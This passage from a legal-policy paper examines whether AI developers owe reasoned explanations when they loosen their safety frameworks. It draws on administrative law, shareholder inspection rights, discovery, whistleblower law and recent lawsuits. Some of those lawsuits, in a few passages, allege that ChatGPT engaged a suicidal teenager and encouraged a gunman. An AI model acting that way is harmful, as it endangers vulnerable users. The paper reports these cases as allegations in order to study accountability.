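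The strict rate held up better during the checks, moving from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate drops to 49% if each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments in it changed. Zhu had no comparison group, so these rates don't show whether insurers or drug companies describe their revisions any better.

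Stelling, Murray and colleagues had already concluded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that some commitments appeared to have weakened "without clear justification". Their work only partly confirms Zhu's findings, because Zhu took some of the examples that guided the coding from it. The individual cases are the strongest evidence, since anyone can compare the two texts with the company's account.

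### Justification and enumeration

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which states why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists each changed commitment and the direction of its change. The American statutes require only a justification, and Zhu thinks a developer can satisfy even the EU's changelog duty with a general statement about a whole class of commitments.

A developer can give reasons for revising its policy without listing every change, or list a change without giving reasons. Anthropic published pages of reasons for version 3.0 but no full list of changes. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. In 2026, its changelog recorded a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" without giving a reason.

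Agency law rarely has to separate disclosing a change from explaining it. In *State Farm*, the parties knew which rule NHTSA had cancelled, so they could argue about why. A safety framework may contain dozens of commitments, and a revision can alter most of them at once. People can't test the reasons for a change they haven't noticed. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks a company against the current text will also treat every unannounced change as the new baseline.

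Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet most of this requirement automatically. When Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries, on the strict reading, omitted two. But Anthropic never stated the direction of those two, and in a longer document readers could miss a few important edits among hundreds of trivial ones.

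In June 2026, Anthropic recorded in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it keeps for legal purposes, that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down. Readers could not compare the texts, because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had described a change to its voluntary policy in the same words, but it published a redline of that change.

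## Whether public-law duties belong on private companies

Zhu counted how much developers leave unexplained, which does not establish whether they owe anyone an explanation. The argument that they do has three premises. The first is that some private decisions govern people who never agreed to them. The second is that the duty to give reasons arises from power over other people, whether or not a public body holds it. The third is that the duty would restrain a company much as it restrains an agency.

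### Decisions that reach people who never agreed

Much of the case for the first premise comes from the study of international bodies. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued that many bodies now regulate across borders without answering to any one country's courts or voters. They used the term "global administrative law" for the rules and practices that make these bodies more accountable, including openness, participation, reasoned decisions and review. Some of the bodies are private. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had adopted more than 13,000 standards for products and processes, and the World Trade Organization relied on them in its decisions. A manufacturer could therefore have to meet a standard it had no part in writing. National law usually treats private standard-setters as clubs. Kingsbury and colleagues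 "cautiously" proposed treating some of them as administrators, because there is often no public authority to do the job at the global level.

*Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) uses "disregard" to describe a wrong that global regulatory bodies can do. A decision-maker disregards people if it does not find out how a decision will affect them, gives them no chance to submit evidence, or ignores their interests when it explains itself. One of Stewart's examples is the United Nations, which refused to pay compensation after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti and about 8,000 people died. Stewart argues that whether a private body owes people regard depends on how much power it has, what kind of power it is, how badly its decisions can hurt people, and whether public authorities can monitor and correct it.

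Hannah Bloch-Wehba applied global administrative law to online platforms in *Global Platform Governance* (2019). Platforms decide what billions of people may post, and governments often press them to remove material without issuing a formal order that a court could review. Bloch-Wehba argued that companies governing speech in this way should meet public-law standards such as openness and review.

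Safety frameworks fit this premise less well. ISO and the platforms make rules for other people, but a developer that raises its bioweapons threshold does not. It exposes people to risk, as a chemical plant does by storing more chlorine, which isn't governing in the usual sense. However, the people exposed have even less chance to refuse than platform users, who can leave, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic. The premise would be more accurate if it said that some private decisions impose serious risks on people who never agreed to them.

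Stewart's three factors favour a duty to give reasons. The possible harm is catastrophic, and California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. If a regulator set binding thresholds instead, the case for making companies explain their own would be weaker.

### Power or public status?

American constitutional law gives more weight to public status than to power. *The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman, 2000) contrasts two U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held a private doctor to the Constitution because he treated prisoners under contract with the state, which owed them medical care. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), it refused to treat a private school as part of the state, although the school taught children with special needs and got most of its money from public funds. A frontier developer is further from government than either the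 doctor or the school, since no state has hired it to set safety thresholds. Freeman traces the distinction between public and private to a belief, deep in American legal culture, that public power threatens liberty more than private power does.

Some opponents of privatisation also think public status matters in itself. Volokh (2026) describes their search for a theory of what makes public provision distinctively good, even if a private system produced equally good results. If there is such a theory, a company could not gain an agency's standing by explaining itself well, though it might still owe an explanation to the people it puts at risk.

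Governments can also bargain for public-law duties, which avoids the question of a company's status. Freeman (2006), in *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization*, uses the term "publicization" for companies committing themselves to public goals in exchange for lucrative public work. Freeman (2001), in *The Contracting State*, predicted growing pressure to write public-law norms such as fairness and rationality into government contracts. A government that buys AI models could, for example, require the seller to explain every framework change. But this would bind a company only for as long as it wanted the contract.

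English courts have gone further, subjecting a private body to judicial review without any bargain. In the 1980s the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers in Britain under a code it had written itself. It had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it policed. They obeyed because the Stock Exchange and government departments could act against those that did not. A company called Datafin complained that a rival bidder had broken the code, and the panel rejected the complaint. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal considered what the panel did, as well as where its power came from, and held that it could review the panel's decision.

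Datafin lost anyway, because the court found no fault with the panel's decision. Donaldson also expected courts to let the panel's decisions take effect and to correct its errors afterwards for future cases, so that companies could not use lawsuits to stall a takeover.

Later judges kept the *Datafin* principle narrow. The Jockey Club disqualified the Aga Khan's filly, which had won the 1989 Oaks, after a drug test. The Court of Appeal refused to review that decision because the club's power over owners came from their agreement and was not governmental, even though the club dominated British racing. In 2018 the same court refused to review the accountancy firm KPMG, which had checked the compensation that Barclays offered to businesses after mis-selling them financial products. It refused even though the financial regulator had agreed the scheme with the bank.

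A developer that writes a safety policy for itself would probably fall outside *Datafin* too. If courts could review its decisions, it still might not have to explain them, because English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons even on public bodies.

### A missing engineer and two doctors

Courts have sometimes imposed a similar duty under contract law, regardless of whether the decision-maker is public. In 2009 Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP's investigators thought suicide was the most likely explanation, a manager accepted their view, and the company refused to pay his widow.

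In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employment contract let BP withhold death benefits if, in its opinion, an employee's own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that an engineer who disappeared from his ship had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled against BP by three votes to two, holding that it had to form its opinion rationally. The majority borrowed the test that courts apply to public bodies, which required BP to consider what was relevant, ignore what was not, and avoid a conclusion that no reasonable employer could reach. Because suicide is improbable, BP needed cogent evidence of it, and the majority thought it had too little. Lady Hale justified the requirement partly by the conflict of interest that arises when one party to a contract makes decisions affecting both.

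A developer has that conflict when it judges whether its own safeguard is still worth keeping. But the people at risk usually have no contract with the developer, and *Braganza* does not require a company to publish its reasons. English judges have also declined to apply the *Braganza* test to some unqualified contractual rights, such as a right to terminate.

California has an older doctrine, the common-law right of fair procedure. Freeman explains that for more than a century, courts have required private associations that control an important economic interest to follow fair procedures. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), a professional society had rejected an orthodontist's application without giving him a proper chance to answer the complaint against him. The California Supreme Court held that he was entitled to that chance and that the society's decision had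 to be rational. Courts have applied similar requirements to private hospitals, health insurers and a nursing home that wanted to remove a resident.

Freeman doubted that such cases would transform private law, partly because companies could presumably write the duty out of their contracts. The California Supreme Court limited that tactic the same year in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000). MetLife had removed an obstetrician from its lists of preferred doctors under a clause that let it do so without cause. The court held, four to three, that the clause could not take away his right to fair procedure if he could show that the insurer was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area.

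These decisions show that courts can require private bodies to decide rationally or fairly without declaring them part of the government. But the claimants in these cases, a bidder, a widow, an orthodontist and an obstetrician, were each challenging a decision about their own interests, whereas a framework change is not a decision about any particular person. Common-law courts have not developed a comparable right for members of the public when a company's general policy puts them at risk, so a legislature would have to create one.

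### Would the duty restrain a company?

According to Stewart, giving reasons makes someone accountable only if somebody also has the authority to demand an account, judge it and impose a consequence. If nobody can reject a company's reasons, the company has less to fear from writing bad ones than an agency that may have to defend its reasons in court.

Stewart thinks reasons can have some effect even without a court, especially if a body also publishes its information and lets outsiders comment. Other organisations can then examine its work before deciding whether to adopt its rules. Insurers and large customers could in principle do the same with a developer's framework. But in 2005 Kingsbury and colleagues found that global bodies generally did not explain their rules, although anti-doping authorities had to give a written, reasoned decision when they acted against an athlete. A change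 to a developer's framework is closer to a rule than to a doping case. The Basel Committee of banking supervisors was an exception, publishing drafts of its new capital requirements and giving reasons as it revised them.

Boxing offers a closer parallel. Stewart reports that the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal, overturned a boxer's exclusion from the Olympics because a federation had departed from its established rules without a reasoned basis. The boxer had been entitled to expect the federation to follow them. The federation was also a private body, but the tribunal had the power to overrule it. Requiring a company to give reasons would therefore restrain it only if the law also supplied a reviewer.

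### A company's own purposes

An agency must serve the purpose its legislature set, whereas a company's owners risk their own money for purposes they choose. They may close a factory or drop a product without giving outsiders a reason. This difference matters in court because judges test an agency's reasons against its statute. NHTSA could not properly cancel a seatbelt rule because it expected to earn more, though a carmaker could cancel a model for that reason. A court that demanded good reasons from a company would first have to decide what the company's purpose was, and might end up running the company.

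Freeman warns that detailed procedures, hearings and appeals could destroy the advantages of involving private organisations. An American law that requires companies to give explanations must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of company speech.

These points defeat the case for applying all of administrative law to companies, but they have less force against a duty confined to risks that fall on other people. Companies pursuing their own ends have never been free to endanger strangers carelessly, and negligence law applies whatever those ends are. BP was pursuing lawful interests when it refused to pay Mrs Braganza, and the court still required it to act rationally, though not charitably. A legislature can supply the missing purpose by requiring a developer to explain how a change affects catastrophic risk, without requiring it to justify its prices or products.

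SB 53 also gives developers a power that ordinary companies lack. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that amends its framework changes its own legal obligations. A factory that wanted a looser pollution permit would have to persuade a regulator, but a developer can loosen its own terms and explain afterwards. The developer's self-interest is a reason to scrutinise this power more closely. Freeman notes that American state courts are warier of giving public power to private parties than to agencies, largely because private parties may use it to benefit themselves.

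### Reasons as a source of false legitimacy

Another objection comes from people who want companies to have less power and fear that better procedure would entrench the power they have. Kingsbury and colleagues raised this objection to their own project. On a radical view, global institutions serve rich countries and dominant economic classes, so making them more orderly would barely reduce the injustice and would help to legitimate it. They called this objection "certainly plausible" and thought that reformers and revolutionaries were each probably right in some way.

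Nobody elected or appointed an AI developer to decide how much bioweapons risk the public should bear. If a developer published careful reasons and invited comments, its decision might start to look like a regulator's, and legislators might feel less need to set a limit themselves. However good its reasons are, a developer cannot use them to show that it exercised delegated power properly, as NHTSA can, because nobody delegated any power to it.

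But a developer that gives no reasons has just as much power. Kingsbury and colleagues also thought that describing global bodies as administrators could give critics something definite to attack, and published reasons can too. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, critics could dispute its premises because it had stated them. California's experience supports both sides, since voluntary frameworks did not stop the state from legislating, but the legislature built its law around them instead of setting limits itself. The objection is a good argument against accepting explanations in place of limits, but a state can require both.

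### Mass decisions

Online platforms make far too many decisions to explain each one properly. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2023) argues that regulators wrongly see content moderation as a series of small court cases, and so give users individual reviews after the fact. Douek thinks correcting errors one by one cannot govern such a large and changing system, and that regulators should instead look at the decisions a platform makes before a particular post comes up, such as how it designs its systems. The online legal scholarship journal Jotwell reviewed an earlier draft and summed up its advice as learning from administrative law instead of judicial process.

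Douek's argument is strong against requiring AI developers to give a reason every time a model refuses a request. It is much weaker against requiring them to explain changes to their frameworks, which are few and come before the individual cases. It even supports examining frameworks, since one changed threshold can affect every later model.

It also suggests that regulators should look beyond a framework's text, because a developer may change how it runs its tests or who decides whether a model has passed without changing the framework. A duty triggered only by new wording would not cover those changes, even if they affected safety more than a revised sentence did.

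### The same threshold, relaxed twice

Suppose a U.S. agency bars the release of any AI model that raises novices' success rate on certain bioweapons-related laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points. It then raises the limit to 20. Suppose instead that no such agency exists, and a company makes the same change to its own framework. Each publishes the same memo with three reasons: the old limit produced false alarms, new filters block most dangerous requests, and foreign rivals have already released models that would fail the old limit.

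The agency owes its explanation to the public its rule protected, and people with a sufficient stake could challenge it in court. Judges would ask why the agency had not kept the old limit and improved the test, and whether its statute allowed it to consider foreign competition. If the statute did not, they could overturn the change because the agency had relied on the third reason, even if that reason was true.

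If SB 53 applied to it, the company would owe the public an honest justification. It would not have to discuss a better test, and it could respond to foreign rivals without anyone's permission. Its directors would owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who might approve of its conduct. The company would owe the people at risk reasonable care at most, and a court would probably consider whether it had taken that care only after somebody had been hurt.

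The two changes are equally dangerous to a person who might catch the disease. In both cases, they have the same interest in knowing how often the old test gave false alarms, how well the filters work and why nobody fixed the test. The company should owe as full an explanation as the agency on those points. It should not have to show that responding to rivals served a public purpose, because it never claimed to be acting for the public, but it should have to say that competition was a reason and whether it would have made the change without that pressure.

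Both memos could also give a fourth reason, that the change will bring in more money. That reason would normally be improper for the agency but is lawful for the company. It may also be the company's reason that people at risk would most like to know. If courts treated it as improper for companies too, companies would leave it out of their memos.

The two also differ in who can demand an explanation. Mrs Braganza could sue because BP's decision determined whether she would be paid. A looser bioweapons threshold endangers everyone a little, and most people would struggle to show a court that it had wronged them in particular. Legislators who want the company to give the public an explanation therefore have to specify who can demand it.

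## The missing record, and lawsuits as a substitute for it

People who are given a company's reasons also need a way to check them. A court reviewing an agency's decision compares the agency's stated reasons with its record. Companies don't have to keep an equivalent record, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal documents and make their executives testify under oath. Some lawsuits have revealed more than an agency's record would have, though usually years after the decision and in cases brought by plaintiffs who said they had already suffered a loss.

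### What companies keep

When someone challenges a rule in court, the agency assembles the studies, public comments and memos behind it and certifies this record to the judge. Explanations written later, like the sworn statements in *Overton Park*, do not belong in the record.

A company that raises a danger threshold also produces documents, such as test results, drafts, chat messages, a lawyer's memo and perhaps a paragraph in the board's minutes. Nobody has to collect them or identify which ones the decision-maker read. Some laws make companies keep particular documents, such as tax records, and SB 53 makes a developer keep unredacted copies of documents that it publishes in redacted form. Otherwise, a company may generally delete its documents until it has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

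An agency's record usually leaves out internal debates, because courts let officials deliberate in private, and judges rarely allow challengers to question the officials. A lawsuit against a company, however, can uncover an email in which a researcher objected to a change, and the executive's reply. If the lawsuit reaches discovery and the emails still exist, it can show more about the real motive for a decision than an agency's record would.

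### What shareholders can inspect

Shareholders can sometimes see internal documents without suing over the decision itself. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporate code lets shareholders inspect a company's "books and records". A shareholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

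Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it. That test is easy to pass, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025). In a case against Amazon, the Delaware Supreme Court called it the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. The court accepted as evidence lawsuits and investigations that had advanced beyond bare allegations, even though no court had ruled on the merits. In a case against Paramount, a judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources.

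Shareholders can now inspect a much narrower set of records. Delaware courts had gradually extended section 220 from formal documents to emails and texts, some of them many years old, as the law firm Cooley (2025) describes. The state legislature reversed most of this in March 2025. It defined "books and records" as a list of formal documents, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and any materials given to the board in connection with its actions. The new limits cover demands made after 17 February 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

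A court can still order a company to produce emails in two situations. If the company lacks certain formal documents, such as board minutes, the court may order their "functional equivalent". Otherwise, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" for specific records and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are necessary and essential. Holmes and colleagues explain that before the amendments, a shareholder only had to show a need on the balance of probabilities.

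Suppose a shareholder wants to know why a developer weakened its safety framework. If the board approved the change, the shareholder might get the minutes and the slides that the directors saw. If executives approved it on their own, there might be no board documents about it. The shareholder would also need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and a belief that the new threshold is too high probably wouldn't be enough. Even if the shareholder got documents, the public might learn nothing, because the company can impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions and redact material unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

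Most people who worry about catastrophic risk own no shares in the company that worries them, and a private company can choose its investors. Employees often hold shares, but a company might ask them to waive their inspection rights by contract. The law firm Duane Morris reports that a Delaware court has left open whether such a waiver is valid.

### How discovery works

A lawsuit can produce much more information through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Section 220 does not restrict discovery, so a shareholder who sues the company can ask for as much as any other litigant.

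Getting to discovery is the hard part. A plaintiff needs a legal claim and, in federal court, a concrete injury or a substantial and imminent risk of one. The complaint must also survive a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Plaintiffs often must pass this test before they see the documents that might prove their case. xAI, for example, accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets through former xAI employees. A judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again.

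A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant documents. If it loses electronic files it should have kept, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the files were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A plaintiff who fears deletion can ask for documents early. Apple did so after accusing OpenAI of using former employees to get secret information. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that the judge sped up part of OpenAI's document production and called Apple's concerns about preservation "well-taken".

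Each side then requests documents from the other. These requests must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, so a plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's conversations with one teenager will struggle to get files about bioweapons tests. Lawyers also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath outside court, normally for up to seven hours each in federal cases. The requests that plaintiffs must answer can be painful. In a suit over a teenager's death, OpenAI asked his family for a list of the people who attended his memorial.

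Attorney-client privilege lets companies withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company isn't entitled to hide a bad test result by emailing it to a lawyer, but it can try, and the other side may not find out. In litigation over social media addiction, plaintiffs' lawyers accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to company hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. A judge ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

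Even after a company hands over a document, the public may never read it. The parties usually agree to a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. A document normally becomes public only when someone files it with the court or shows it at trial, and the company can ask the judge to seal it. If the case settles first, the plaintiffs' lawyers usually have to return or destroy what they received.

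### OpenAI's safety reviews under oath

Some of the most detailed sworn testimony about safety decisions at a frontier developer came from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying that mission for profit. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

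*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Safety was relevant only as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, but several witnesses discussed it anyway.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific account. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model could skip the internal board's pre-release review. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing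 ChatGPT without telling it (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the company's preparations for more advanced AI, said OpenAI had dissolved her team and another devoted to keeping AI under human control.

All of this is evidence, which has more weight than an allegation but less than a finding. Musk's lawyer also asserted that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. An expert on nonprofits, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, told jurors that a board could not accept such conduct. Piedmont Exedra explains that he was assuming the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion doesn't help prove that account.

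Other facts complicate the witnesses' accounts. Murati said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. Zilis has four children with Musk and worked for one of his companies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged after two weeks of testimony. The emails, texts and pages of Brockman's private journal shown in court mostly concerned money and control.

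The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026) or decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A court reviewing an agency must say whether the agency's reasons were adequate once it reaches the merits, but this court could dismiss the case without assessing any safety decision.

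The public got Zilis's testimony about the release of ChatGPT regardless of the verdict, but only in May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Helen Toner, another former director, had already said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned of the release from Twitter. The trial was still valuable because it put a similar account under oath and exposed the witness to cross-examination.

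### A loosened rule and a death

*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to a dispute about a framework change. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August and amended their complaint in October to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm.

OpenAI published these rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 the company published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec required the chatbot not to change the subject or end the conversation when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but to let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. In February 2025, also according to the complaint, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content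 to the risky subjects that require extra care. The family alleges that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged.

Anyone can check the change in wording by comparing the published texts. The motive is an allegation, and the change also has an innocent explanation: a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. If OpenAI had published its reasons and evidence when it changed the rule, outsiders could have weighed the two explanations while the rule was in force. Instead, the family has to look for the reasons through discovery.

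OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by evading safeguards. It filed the chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. These arguments concern what caused one death and who was responsible, so OpenAI could win on all of them without explaining why it had changed the rule.

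Internal messages from Meta come closer to showing how a company weighed a safety objection. New Mexico obtained them in a child-safety lawsuit, and they became public in January 2026. Safety staff had objected to plans for chatbot companions that could engage in romantic role-play. Notes from one meeting recorded that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a less restrictive policy than the staff had proposed. Meta accused the state of selecting the messages unfairly and said they showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Outsiders could at least see who had objected and why, which company announcements almost never include.

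Many more cases may reach discovery. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in one week of October 2026. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations in these complaints, and some may fail before the plaintiffs see many documents. A woman suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

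### The tobacco archive

The best example of what litigation can reveal is an archive of tobacco companies' internal documents at the University of California, San Francisco. It holds more than 14 million documents, including research reports, marketing plans and letters between executives. Anyone can search it online for free, and historians and health researchers have used it to reconstruct what the companies knew about smoking and when.

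The record of what cigarette companies knew about their products took more than four decades of lawsuits to produce. American smokers began suing the companies in 1954, and the companies beat or outlasted nearly all of the suits. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The public learned of his memo 31 years later, a few weeks after the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

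That memo came to light through a leak, not discovery. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages, which reached journalists and a professor in San Francisco in 1994. The same year, Minnesota sued the industry and used discovery to obtain more than 30 million pages. The companies withheld many other documents as privileged. The judge ordered them to release about 39,000 of these because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud.

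Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies and a wider settlement with 46 states that November required the companies to make their documents public. Most plaintiffs could not have won that term, but a state can afford years of discovery and may care more than an injured smoker does about publishing the results. The companies had also kept their papers. By the time the archive opened, smoking had killed millions of people, so the states could easily show a harm to sue over.

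### Employees who report

Williams obtained the Yeaman memo without a judge's permission, at the risk of being sued. Employees can also reveal a decision before it has hurt anyone. A frontier developer's staff are often the only people outside its management who know why a framework changed.

SB 53 legally protects employees who report safety concerns if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop such reports. A large developer must also provide an anonymous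 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, or an engineer who happens to read a revealing message but does no safety work. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) has a harsher title than the statute deserves, but late amendments did narrow who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law partly fills these gaps by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. Neither law gives similar protection to an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

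A framework change also may not qualify as something to report. If a developer published a false justification, an employee who knew the truth could report a violation. If the published reasons were true but left out the most important one, the employee would have to argue that the omission made the statement misleading, or that the change created a specific and substantial danger. Such a danger is hard to show when the change concerns a threshold that no model has yet reached.

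Even if an employee makes a report, the public might not learn of it. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General only has to publish anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes it safer for employees to report, but it usually means that only the enforcer learns what they know.

### When nobody has been hurt yet

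Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model with dangerous biological abilities until outside experts approve its safeguards. In January it drops the promise, explaining that its own tests have become reliable enough. It releases such a model in March, and nothing bad happens. Its internal emails show that executives also worried that outside review would delay the release until after a rival's. The table shows who could find out about that worry within a couple of years.

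| Who asks | What could surface | When | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | The published justification | Within 30 days of the change, if SB 53 applies | Everyone |
| A shareholder | Board minutes and slides, if the board acted | Weeks if the company cooperates, months if it resists | The shareholder, probably under confidentiality limits |
| A customer whose contract included the promise | Emails relevant to the contract | Perhaps a year or more after suing | The customer's lawyers, then the public if the case reaches trial |
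| California's Attorney General | Emails, test results and testimony, by subpoena | Whenever the office suspects a violation | The office, then the public if it sues |
| A safety employee | Whatever that employee knows | Immediately | The Attorney General, or someone inside the company |

The table has no separate row for people who might die in a pandemic, because they can see no more than any other member of the public. They would probably lack the injury or imminent risk that a federal court requires to hear a lawsuit. Investors who lost money because of a misleading explanation would have a different claim, but it would depend on their losses, not on the danger to the public.

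The Attorney General could obtain the most evidence but has little reason to look, because the company's justification is plausible and the emails that contradict it are inside the company. The most likely way for the truth to emerge is for an employee to report it, the office to demand the emails, and the state then to sue over a misleading statement. Each step depends on someone choosing to act. But a court reviewing an agency's decision would receive the record automatically once someone with standing challenged the decision.

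If a disaster followed, the victims could sue and demand the emails. They would have to prove that the outside experts would have caught the problem, and that this model, rather than a textbook or another company's model, had made the difference. The developer might be able to pay only a fraction of the damage. Even a plaintiff with ample money can obtain years of documents and still lose because he sued too late, as Musk did.

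### Writing less down

Some companies write less down because they know their documents may end up in court. In 2008, for example, Google told employees to be careful what they wrote because of its legal troubles, and it set many internal chats to be deleted after a day by default. It kept deleting chats even after it should have been preserving them for litigation. In 2023 a judge told the jury in an antitrust case that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Google lost. Another judge, who ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid a paper trail but did not sanction the company for them.

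Section 220 has prompted similar advice. An article on the legal site Mondaq recommends avoiding or limiting informal messages to directors, so that there is no record of the board doing business that way. The article and Holmes and colleagues also recommend detailed minutes, because a company with good minutes has a better argument against handing over its emails. Discovery and inspection rights may therefore change what companies write more than how much they write. Directors could get a careful account, perhaps reviewed by a lawyer, while people argue candidly over the phone, which would leave anyone trying to learn why a safeguard was removed worse off.

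Individuals may react the same way. Brockman testified that seeing his journal used in the trial was "very painful", according to Wang. An executive who followed the case might reasonably decide not to keep a journal. The same fear could discourage a safety researcher from writing down a warning, and the company could then lose both the benefit of the warning and the evidence of it.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers would reduce their legal exposure by documenting how they trade risks against benefits, and why. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and a company can use its own analysis to show that it took care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good documentation of governance can reduce liability. This should hold for a developer that weighed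 the risks properly. Documentation would do much less to protect a developer that dropped a safeguard to beat a rival, and that is the developer whose documents the public would most need to see. Nuclear operators also have less freedom than AI developers to leave such records unwritten, because inspectors can demand them.

Agencies have an incentive to document their reasons, because a court is likely to reject a decision that the record does not support. But in an ordinary lawsuit the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so the company usually benefits if a document was never written.

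## Who could review a developer's reasons, and how deferentially

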